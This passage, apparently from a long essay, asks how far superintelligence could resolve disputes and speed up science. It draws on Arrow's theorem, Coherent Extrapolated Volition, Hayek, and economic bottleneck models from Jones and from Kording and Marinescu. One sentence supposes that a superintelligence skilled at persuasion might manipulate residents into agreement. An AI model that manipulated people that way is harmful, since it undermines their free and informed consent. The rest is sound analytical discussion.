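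Intractable problems are far more common. A computer could solve them in principle but would take too long. Suppose the city chooses among 60 small plots instead of three large sites, and the value of each plot depends on which others it develops, since new homes share roads and schools. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or about a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 37 years. With 70 plots, it would need about 37,000 years.

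In computer science, P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Choosing the plots is NP-complete if the question is whether any selection within the budget reaches a certain value. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

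The AI researcher Drew McDermott used this belief to argue against Chalmers, whose case for machines that go beyond human level relied on an "extendible method", a way of building AI that engineers can easily improve. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) argued that no such method exists unless P equals NP. He assumed that each improved program must quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that this size must grow with each improvement.

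Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of Yudkowsky's institute, replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They agreed that P and NP are probably different but said that an intelligence explosion doesn't require solving large NP-complete problems quickly. People can't do that either, and a program only has to improve until it vastly outperforms people. McDermott accepted their answer, but he also objected, in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a small extension to get past human level, after which the more intelligent systems would find new methods.

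The writer Ramez Naam made a related argument. If a mind *N* times as capable takes *N*² times as much work to design, a machine twice as capable as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team. The new machine would be about 70 percent as capable as its designer, so the intelligence explosion would stop. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that this calculation assumes a fixed supply of computing power, which a capable machine might increase.

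The same essay gives the main reason why intractability matters less than it seems to. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people can often manage with a good answer in an ordinary case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. A housing plan that close to the best one would be more than good enough for a city. Complexity limits every intelligence, but it doesn't rule out planning much better than human planners do.

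### When people want incompatible things

Even if the city can calculate everything, its residents will still disagree. Suppose three residents vote on the three sites. The renter likes the rail yard best because it is close to work and nobody would lose a home there. The shopkeeper wants customers on the high street and fears that the rail yard would get its own shops. The homeowner lives beside the high street and wants the building work as far away as possible. The table shows how they rank the sites and how much they like each one, scored out of ten.

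| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | Rail yard (10) | High street (8) | Meadow (0) |
| Shopkeeper | High street (10) | Meadow (2) | Rail yard (0) |
| Homeowner | Meadow (10) | Rail yard (5) | High street (0) |

The rail yard beats the high street by two votes to one, since the renter and the homeowner both prefer it. The high street beats the meadow by the same margin, as the meadow does the rail yard. Whichever site the city picks, a majority would rather have another. If the city votes on two sites and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting determines which site wins. If the rail yard faces the high street first, it wins and then loses to the meadow. If the high street faces the meadow first, the rail yard is the final winner, and if the meadow faces the rail yard first, the high street is.

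Such cycles need not be common. If three voters ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent. But the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine the rankings of two or more people into one consistent group ranking of three or more options. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

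- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

A superintelligence could not find a rule that Arrow missed, because he proved that there is none. It could get round the theorem by using the residents' scores as well as their rankings. If it adds up the scores, the high street wins with 18 points, ahead of the rail yard with 15 and the meadow with 12. But the scores don't show whether ten points mean as much to the homeowner as to the renter. If the homeowner feels everything twice as strongly and the machine doubles her scores, the order reverses, and the meadow wins with 22 points, ahead of the rail yard with 20 and the high street with 18. Perhaps a machine could measure the strength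 of people's feelings in their brains. Someone would still have to decide whether strong feelings deserve more weight, and giving them more would reward people who are easily upset.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's (2004) answer, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was to look past what people want now. He imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would obey him without helping him. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B.

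Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but would be horrified by that wish without the hatred, the machine would leave the wish out. It would then look for wishes that people would share under these conditions, weighing how strong and clear each wish was as well as how many people held it. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

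Yudkowsky thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not fill everyone's life with them. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, it would leave their options open. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should fail visibly and safely.

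He meant this only as a starting point. The machine would first work out what arrangement people wanted, which might be quite different. Its original program would contain nothing about "whether Germany or France gets the Alsace-Lorraines", and he refused to include a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the plan failed, the programmers could try perhaps two others. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and he thought having much more than that would amount to choosing the result themselves.

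The plan could work well in the city if the conflict comes from a mistake. Suppose the shopkeeper learns that people living at the rail yard would do most of their shopping on the high street. He moves the rail yard up to second place, above the meadow. The rail yard now beats both the high street and the meadow by two votes to one, so better information has ended the cycle without anyone overruling anyone else.

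But the homeowner may understand everything and still want quiet. Arrow's theorem applies to extrapolated wishes too if they form a cycle. Yudkowsky can avoid it by counting how strong the wishes are, but then he has to decide again whose scores to double. Leaving the options open doesn't avoid the problem either, because if the city waits, nobody builds homes, which suits the homeowner and hurts the renter. A rule that makes it easier to block changes than to make them favours people who are content with what they have. Yudkowsky soon came to treat his rules about agreement as provisional, partly because he worried that they would make large improvements too hard.

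He also admitted that the result might be cruel. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent, and he called this "a real possibility". He would not add a safeguard, because that would replace humanity's judgment with the programmers'. The Last Judge could refuse the outcome but not improve it.

Another difficulty is that people can develop in more than one direction. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. It is hard to say which of the computer scientist's interests were already in the hunter-gatherer and which came from his education. One teacher might try to make a man named Fred wiser by sending him to church, another by sending him to LessWrong,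 and the two resulting Freds might never agree. Yudkowsky would let Fred's own idea of wisdom set the direction, but Fred may have no clear idea of wisdom, or more than one. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting methods might lead to different results, and said he didn't mind as long as the world was a nice place to live. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that there is one right answer.

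### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the usual picture of economic problems was wrong because much of the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. It consists of scattered facts about particular times and places, such as which builder has an idle crane this month. Prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere start to save it without having to find out whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

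In the 1960s the socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that computers could now do the market's calculations faster than the market. Hayek was more concerned with how planners would get the figures to put into those calculations. A superintelligence with sensors everywhere could collect far more information than any ministry, including the location of every crane. But some facts are known only to individuals, who may have reasons to lie about them. If the city asks landowners the lowest price they would accept, they will name a higher one.

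A well-designed rule can sometimes make honesty the best strategy. Suppose three landowners would sell for no less than $20 million, $30 million and $50 million. The city promises to buy from the lowest bidder but to pay the second-lowest bid. An owner who asks for more than his true minimum can't raise the price he gets, and might lose a sale he wanted. If he asks for less, the only thing he might gain is a sale at a loss. So each owner does best by bidding his true minimum, and the city buys the first owner's land for $30 million. The cost of getting honest bids is the $10 million it pays above his minimum.

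Such rules also have limits. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each keep private what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no system of voluntary bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A superintelligence couldn't devise one either. It could avoid the problem only by finding out the two valuations for itself, and the buyer and seller might have good reason to object.

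Hayek later stressed that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A renter may not know how much she values a garden until she has lived without one. A machine might predict her reaction from other people's experience, but it would have more trouble with tastes that nobody has yet acquired. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, who proposed controlling what is hard to predict: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." That is good engineering in a factory, but a city that can't predict where people will want to live could apply it by giving them less choice, which would simplify the calculation and leave the residents worse off.

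### Should anyone calculate the answer?

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people should not hand certain tasks to computers, however well computers could do them. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was dismayed when users confided in it and psychiatrists talked of automating therapy.

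John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself offensive. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes the judgment of someone who has lived a human life. Suppose a city has to force a family out of its home. Besides a correct calculation, the family may want the decision made by someone who has thought about what it is like to lose a home, and whom they can vote out afterwards.

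McCarthy reviewed the book harshly and thought it moralistic. He has a serious case, because human judges can be tired, ignorant or prejudiced, and people harmed by a bad human decision also have a complaint. Weizenbaum's argument shows that people may care about who decides as well as what they decide, and making a machine more intelligent doesn't address that concern. The argument doesn't show that a machine would choose the wrong site. Letting the machine advise while elected councillors decide would meet part of the objection, as long as the councillors sometimes reject its advice.

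Other critics have argued that the habit of seeing everything as computation is an ideology. In his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called it "cybernetic totalism", the belief that patterns of information are the best way to understand everything, including people. He argued that faster chips would not by themselves produce great minds, because software had remained clumsy and fragile even as computers became much faster. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, that engineers could learn methods from the hundreds of regions of the human brain. Kurzweil has been closer to the truth than Lanier, since software has improved enormously, although mostly by learning from examples rather than copying the brain.

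Lanier's later warning, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), has lasted better. He wrote that people can make a machine seem clever by lowering their own standards. A city might score neighbourhoods for "liveability" by their distance from parks and shops, and after a few years its officials might use the word to mean only that distance. Good scores would then look to them like a solution, because they had forgotten what else makes a neighbourhood good to live in.

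David Golumbia, a literary scholar, added a political objection in *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009). He used "computationalism" for the view that minds, and much of society, work like computers, and argued that this view suits large organisations, which use computers to watch and sort everyone else. That may explain why the view is popular, but it could suit them and still be true. Premise 2 also doesn't depend on it. Forecasters use computers to predict storms without assuming that storms are computers, and a machine might find good policies for a city even if the city doesn't work like a computer.

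In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked "solutionism", technologists' habit of treating social and political difficulties as neat problems with technical solutions. An official who blames a housing shortage on slow paperwork, for example, will buy software to process building applications faster. If the real cause is a law against building flats in most of the city, applications to build them there will still be rejected.

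In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) gives the example of schools where officials try to fix unequal results with laptops or AI tutors. He analysed 14 texts that leading figures in AI published between 2017 and 2025, and found that their attitudes varied widely. Faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT appeared, but the extremes also moved further apart. These figures often admitted a risk and then proposed more technology to deal with it. Green (2021), introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, noted that scholars had long argued that technology cannot solve every social problem, but most technologists and journalists had ignored them until a series of scandals in the late 2010s.

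Sometimes, though, a technical solution to a social problem works. The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1966 that it is often easier to invent something than to persuade millions of people to change. If engineers built a fast, cheap train to the meadow, the renter might stop minding the distance, and the city could build there without anyone winning the argument. Morozov's objection applies to people who misunderstand a problem. A superintelligence should misunderstand problems less often than we do, and it might be the first to tell the official to change the law instead of the software.

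### What could a superintelligence add?

The city's decision involves five kinds of work, and a superintelligence would help much more with some than with others.

| Work | What a superintelligence could add | What it could not settle by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Survey every plot and catch errors in the records | Which private facts people should have to reveal |
| Predicting | Forecast rents, traffic and floods for each site | Chance events and some choices that people have yet to make |
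| Weighing interests | Show people what each option would cost the others | How much each person's interests should count |
| Reaching agreement | Think of bargains that nobody had considered | Whether people accept them |
| Enforcing the result | Notice quickly when someone breaks a promise | Who has the right to use force |

Discussions of premise 2 often overlook the fourth row. A machine that can't determine whose interests matter most may still find a plan that everyone prefers to the deadlock. For example, the city could build at the rail yard and give the high street's shopkeepers the first chance to rent the new shops. The shopkeeper might then rank the rail yard second instead of last, which would end the cycle just as better information did. Good negotiators already look for such plans, and a superintelligence could search far more possibilities. But it would also be very good at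 persuasion, and an agreement it manipulated people into would not settle the conflict fairly.

Enforcement would help the city less than it would help the lake in Alexander's essay on Moloch, because the city's residents don't all want the same result.

Several of the objections apply mainly to today's methods. A more capable machine could cope with vague problems, simulate plans that a city can try only once, collect much of the knowledge that Hayek described as scattered among many people, and avoid the mistakes that Morozov describes. These large gains could end many disputes caused by ignorance.

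Other objections apply to any intelligence. Turing's and Arrow's proofs will still hold, and if P and NP are different, exact answers to some large problems will remain impractical to compute. In practice, these proofs matter less than the conflict between what people want. If the renter, the shopkeeper and the homeowner know everything relevant and still want different things, the machine can offer them a bargain or overrule someone. Some philosophers think there is also a true answer about what is fair, which a superintelligence might discover. If they are right, premise 2 could be true even in this case, but the homeowner might fully understand the answer and still vote against it.

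## How much can more intelligence do when other things are scarce?

Nearly everyone would welcome a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and doctors could test whether it worked. For problems like this, the hope depends on premise 3, that a lack of intelligence holds up solutions and that enough intelligence can obtain whatever else they need. In his late 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kelly asked readers to suppose that a machine smarter than people appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He said that "not much" would happen the next day.

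Some Singularitarians expected a superintelligent machine to design artificial proteins within hours, order them from laboratories by email, and have a working nanomachine two days later. Kevin Kelly thought they had confused intelligence with work, a mistake he called thinkism. He argued that even a mind that had read every published paper would lack much of the data it needed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which function at their normal speed.

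Kelly had no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he thought it would ask questions that no person would. So he and the believers disagree about how much faster science could go. He still expected slow and uneven improvement when he talked to Gilman in September 2026 (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

### Getting more out of each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster.

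Sometimes people have had all the data and materials they needed, and lacked only the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but as far as historians know, nobody flew in one until 1783. People can also recognise things from very little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. But they could do this only because they already knew what he looked like. They could have learned very little about a stranger's face from a picture that small.

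On the second question, *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimental science: run each experiment faster, get more information from it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. One robotic system already tested 1,536 compounds at a time. A better reasoner might learn from ten experiments what a worse one needs a thousand to learn. It might also need to know less than Kelly supposed, since doctors could extend life without fully understanding how cells age, by repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up.

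These are good reasons to expect faster science, but running experiments side by side doesn't help when each one depends on the last. With enough robots, a laboratory could run a thousand six-month mouse studies in six months. If researchers needed the results of each study to design the next, four studies would still take two years.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asked of each kind of work how much being smarter helps, and how soon. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots are little use. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and listed five things that would limit what they could do:

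- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own rate, and organisations take time to respond.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Complexity: in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.
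- Constraints from people: a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get results, and it can't make them change their habits.
- Physical laws: a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable, and a computer uses some minimum energy for every bit it erases.

He thinks only the physical laws are absolute limits. The others would hold AI back severely at first, but it would gradually find ways around them. For example, it might invent laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator.

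Amodei expected high returns to intelligence in biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool for measuring or altering living things. He forecast a "compressed 21st century", with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, based on a guess that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He pointed out that the same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

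He also argued that people could have made many of them years earlier. His example was CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they first noticed it. But some of that delay was due to missing evidence. Biologists had seen the DNA sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them for defence until one published in 2007. We can't tell how much of the delay greater intelligence would have saved.

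Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. Both would be at least a hundred times as fast as now, but some experiments have to be done one after another, and a year is too short to finish them however many others run in parallel.

Amodei was less worried about clinical trials. They are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. A drug that works very well needs a smaller study, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months. Treatments for ageing are harder to test. Amodei thought AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but conceded that we might not know it by then, because people would not yet have lived long enough to show it. To know sooner, researchers would need a reliable early sign that a treatment was slowing ageing.

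### A model of bottlenecks

Amodei's figures were guesses, but *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, offered a way to calculate them. Jones treats research as a large number of tasks, such as reading papers, writing code and growing cells. In his model, the effect of machines depends on three quantities, *g*, *C* and *t* (γ, *C* and θ in the paper).

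- *g* is the share of tasks that machines do.
- *C* is the machines' cost advantage. If *C* is 100, a dollar spent on machines gets as much done, on the tasks they can do, as $100 spent on people.
- *t* shows how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. It is below zero, and the lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

Total research output is a kind of average of the work done on each task. If *t* were 1, output would be the ordinary average, and there would be no bottlenecks. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values pull down sharply. As *t* falls towards minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the task with the least work done.

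Jones's Proposition 1 gives the fastest progress that a fixed budget can buy. Suppose a unit of work costs *a* when people do it and *a*/*C* when machines do. The rate of progress is then proportional to

1 ÷ [*g*(*a*/*C*)^(*t*/(*t* − 1)) + (1 − *g*)*a*^(*t*/(*t* − 1))]^((*t* − 1)/*t*)

If people do everything, *g* is zero and the expression shrinks to 1/*a*. Dividing the general case by the all-human case removes *a* and gives

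speed-up = [1 − *g* + *g* × *C*^(*t*/(1 − *t*))]^((1 − *t*)/*t*)

When *t* is −1, this simplifies to 1/(1 − *g* + *g*/√*C*)². If *C* is 100, machines that do half the tasks make research about 3.3 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)²), and machines that do 90 percent of the tasks make it about 28 times as fast (1/(0.1 + 0.09)²). Even if the machines were infinitely good and cost nothing to run, research would be only 4 times as fast in the first case and 100 times as fast in the second.

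The ceiling is 4 because, once half the tasks are free, the whole budget can go to the other half. People then do twice as much work on each of those tasks, and the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4. With stronger bottlenecks, the unlimited half makes up for less of the shortage in the other half, and the ceiling falls towards 2.

| Strength of bottlenecks | *g* = 0.5, *C* = 100 | *g* = 0.5, *C* unlimited | *g* = 0.9, *C* = 100 | *g* = 0.9, *C* unlimited |
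|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = −0.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 39 | 1,000 |
| *t* = −1 | 3.3 | 4 | 28 | 100 |
| *t* = −2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 19 | 32 |
| *t* towards −∞ | 2.0 | 2 | 9.2 | 10 |

The formula agrees with the examples in Jones's paper, which measure speed relative to present-day research instead of all-human research. Jones supposes that machines now do half the tasks and take a third of the spending. With *t* at −1, this implies that *C* is 4 and research is already 1.78 times as fast as it would be with people alone. Infinitely good machines would raise that multiple to 4, which is 2.25 times the present speed, as he found. If AI also took over 90 percent of the tasks that people still do, the ceiling would be 400, or 225 times the present speed, which also matches his figure.

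So the speed-up depends mainly on how many tasks are left to people. Suppose that *t* is −1 and that machines with a hundredfold cost advantage do half the tasks. Making those machines infinitely better would raise the speed-up only from 3.3 to 4, while using the original machines for 90 percent of the tasks would raise it to 28. Jones calculates that to make research ten times as fast as it is now, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people still do, however intelligent it was. It might do far more than that in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but greater intelligence might make only a modest difference in drug development, where much of the work is experimental.

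The evidence that *t* is about −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that *t* seemed to be below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they compared teams made up of different people, not teams using different machines, so the result may not carry over to AI. Jones also points out that one large calculation of the kind economists use every day would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up anywhere near as much.

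Bottlenecks may also occur between fields as well as within them. If cancer research went a hundred times as fast and nothing else changed, people would still die of heart disease and dementia, so how long they lived would depend mostly on the slower fields.

The model overstates what AI can do by assuming that money can always buy more of whatever is scarce. A laboratory can spend more to keep more mice, but the mice won't age any faster. The model may also understate what AI can do, because each calculation treats *g* as given, and a very capable AI might find ways to raise it.

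### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, extend the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. They call anything that changes the physical world an "effector", such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once no waste remains, more intelligence achieves nothing. They call this intelligence saturation. A cook needs a good recipe, for instance, but even with a perfect one, someone still has to cook dinner. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical work because somebody has to be there to do them, although both take a lot of thought.

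In their model, output depends on physical work *P* and intellectual work *I*:

output = [*k* × *P*^*s* + (1 − *k*) × *I*^*s*]^(1/*s*)

Here *k* is the weight of physical work, and *s* equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is below 1, *s* is negative, so the term containing *I* shrinks toward zero as *I* grows without limit, and output levels off at *k*^(1/*s*) × *P*.

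The height of the ceiling depends enormously on σ. Suppose that *P* and *I* both start at 1 and that *k* is 0.2, the value in Kording and Marinescu's main scenario. Unlimited intelligence then multiplies output by 5 if σ is 0.5, by about 11 if σ is 0.6, and by about 2 million if σ is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. So even if the gains from intelligence must eventually level off, output might first grow far beyond anything people have imagined.

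Kording and Marinescu took the 0.6 in their main scenario from estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour in American factories. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the figure they need. Their model is therefore a good explanation of how returns to intelligence could run out, but only weak evidence that this will happen soon.

### Is there a best possible mind?

In these models, intelligence can grow without limit. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks it can't. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, responded to an essay in which he argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In March 2026 he put the point more simply in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quoted in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with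 an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is already very round can't get much rounder.

Suppose we measure intelligence as the share of useful information a mind extracts from its evidence. If people already extract 80 percent, a perfect mind would get only a quarter more from the same evidence, but if they extract 1 percent, it would get a hundred times as much. Chollet thinks people are fairly close to the limit, especially when they work with computers, which give them much of a machine's speed and memory.

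He may be right about only some tasks. Machines are far better than people at chess, for example, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think tasks where this is possible are rare. They predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the result depends on chance. But even where people are close to the best possible performance, a small improvement can matter a great deal. Someone who gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent per step.

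Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously but thinks AI could still transform the economy. The human population can't grow quickly, but people can run as many copies of an AI as they can build computers for. AI can also absorb far more detail than a person. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Its staff rely on a vast number of small tricks, and no single employee knows them all. An AI that watched all of a company's workers and instruments at once might learn such tricks and suggest better ones. Smith also suspects that parts of nature follow "cloud laws", patterns that are too complicated for any person to grasp or explain but that AI could still use. If there are many such laws, even large teams of people with computers are further from the best possible mind than Chollet believes.

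### Could machines do the rest?

The models of bottlenecks and saturation assume that AI can't do or replace some physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and that general-purpose robots would do this physical work too. People would have to build the first robots, but the robots could then build factories, laboratories and more robots. Experiments that take a few years would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

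Robots have improved far more slowly than AI. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. Adjusted for inflation, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved about every 13 years, and the decline has slowed. But people designed those robots, mostly for narrow and repetitive jobs, and the price history doesn't show what would happen if AI designed them and could control them well.

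Simulation can also raise *g* by moving work from the laboratory to the computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, whereas finding it by experiment might take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over several decades. Where such data don't exist, as in much of the biology of ageing, researchers have to run the experiments first.

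*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI gets better. That would raise Jones's ceilings considerably. When *t* is −1, each halving of that share quadruples the ceiling, from 4 when people do half the tasks to 16 when they do a quarter and 64 when they do an eighth. The model is a mathematical version of Amodei's idea of gradually finding ways round the limits. But it covers only the thinking part of AI research, and it assumes that the share shrinks without showing that it must.

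*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if one essential physical task can't be automated, people will still have to do it even when computing power is unlimited. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that some things people do easily, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. The paper assumes that a task like this exists, and engineers may prove that wrong for any particular physical skill. But they can't automate consent to a medical trial, because a robot that can give a volunteer an injection still can't agree to the trial on the volunteer's behalf. Better simulations might reduce the number of volunteers that researchers need.

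The last reply is that thinking and physical work may replace each other more easily than Jones supposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies them together, so that

research effort = (thinking)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If thinking became a thousand times as productive, research effort would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126, and further gains in thinking would keep raising it without limit. Jones starts from nearly the same share, about two thirds. But if the same thousandfold gain applied to 70 percent of spending in his model, with *t* at −1, research would go only about 10 times as fast, and no gain could raise that above about 11. Nearly all of this difference comes from the value of *t*, because multiplying the inputs, as the first calculation does, amounts to setting *t*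 at zero.

### Which measurements would decide?

Economists have started to measure these quantities in AI research, the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The main physical input there is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of how easily thinking can replace it, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up its own development without many more chips. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that leading companies run, thinking could hardly replace computing power at all. They had little data, and they plan to run randomised trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that might run short, including human labour, good data, and the computing power needed to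 train and run the models.

For other fields, Jones recommends splitting real projects into tasks and comparing what people and machines achieve on each for the same money. This comparison would give *g* and *C*. One existing test, PaperBench, splits the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 parts that examiners can mark separately. An average test score can't replace the task-by-task comparison, because a system that does nine out of ten tasks perfectly may fail at the one that holds up the rest.

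To find *t*, researchers would have to change the supply of one input at a time. They could give some laboratories much more AI, others more robots and technicians, and a third group both. If thinking and physical work are hard to substitute for each other, the laboratories with only more AI should soon stop improving, while those with both continue. The trial should also record how long each project takes and how many of its experiments had to wait for an earlier result, since money can't shorten that wait.

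Chollet's claim needs a different test, in which successive AI models receive the same data. If newer models keep drawing better conclusions from it, intelligence was still a bottleneck. If they stop improving until they get new data, data was the bottleneck.

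## What has more intelligence achieved so far?

By 2026 AI was capable enough to provide evidence on whether machines can surpass people at all intellectual work (premise 1) and whether a lack of intelligence is what delays solutions (premise 3). The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where research doesn't depend on slow experiments, such as studies of aging in mice, and a computer can check the answer.

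### Proofs that a computer can check

The main tool for checking proofs is Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. But Lean checks only the theorem that someone typed in, so if they left out a condition, it may certify a proof of an easier theorem.

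The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer among large numbers, but irregularly. Bernhard Riemann linked their pattern to the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex values of *s*, and at some of these it equals zero. The hypothesis, as stated in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), is that all the zeros except some "trivial" ones lie on a single line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If true, it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is 78,628, and the true number is 78,498, an error of 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x*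 is always less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π, once *x* is above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. By October, OpenAI had an AI proof of a weaker version, and human experts had worked out its argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written in it, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

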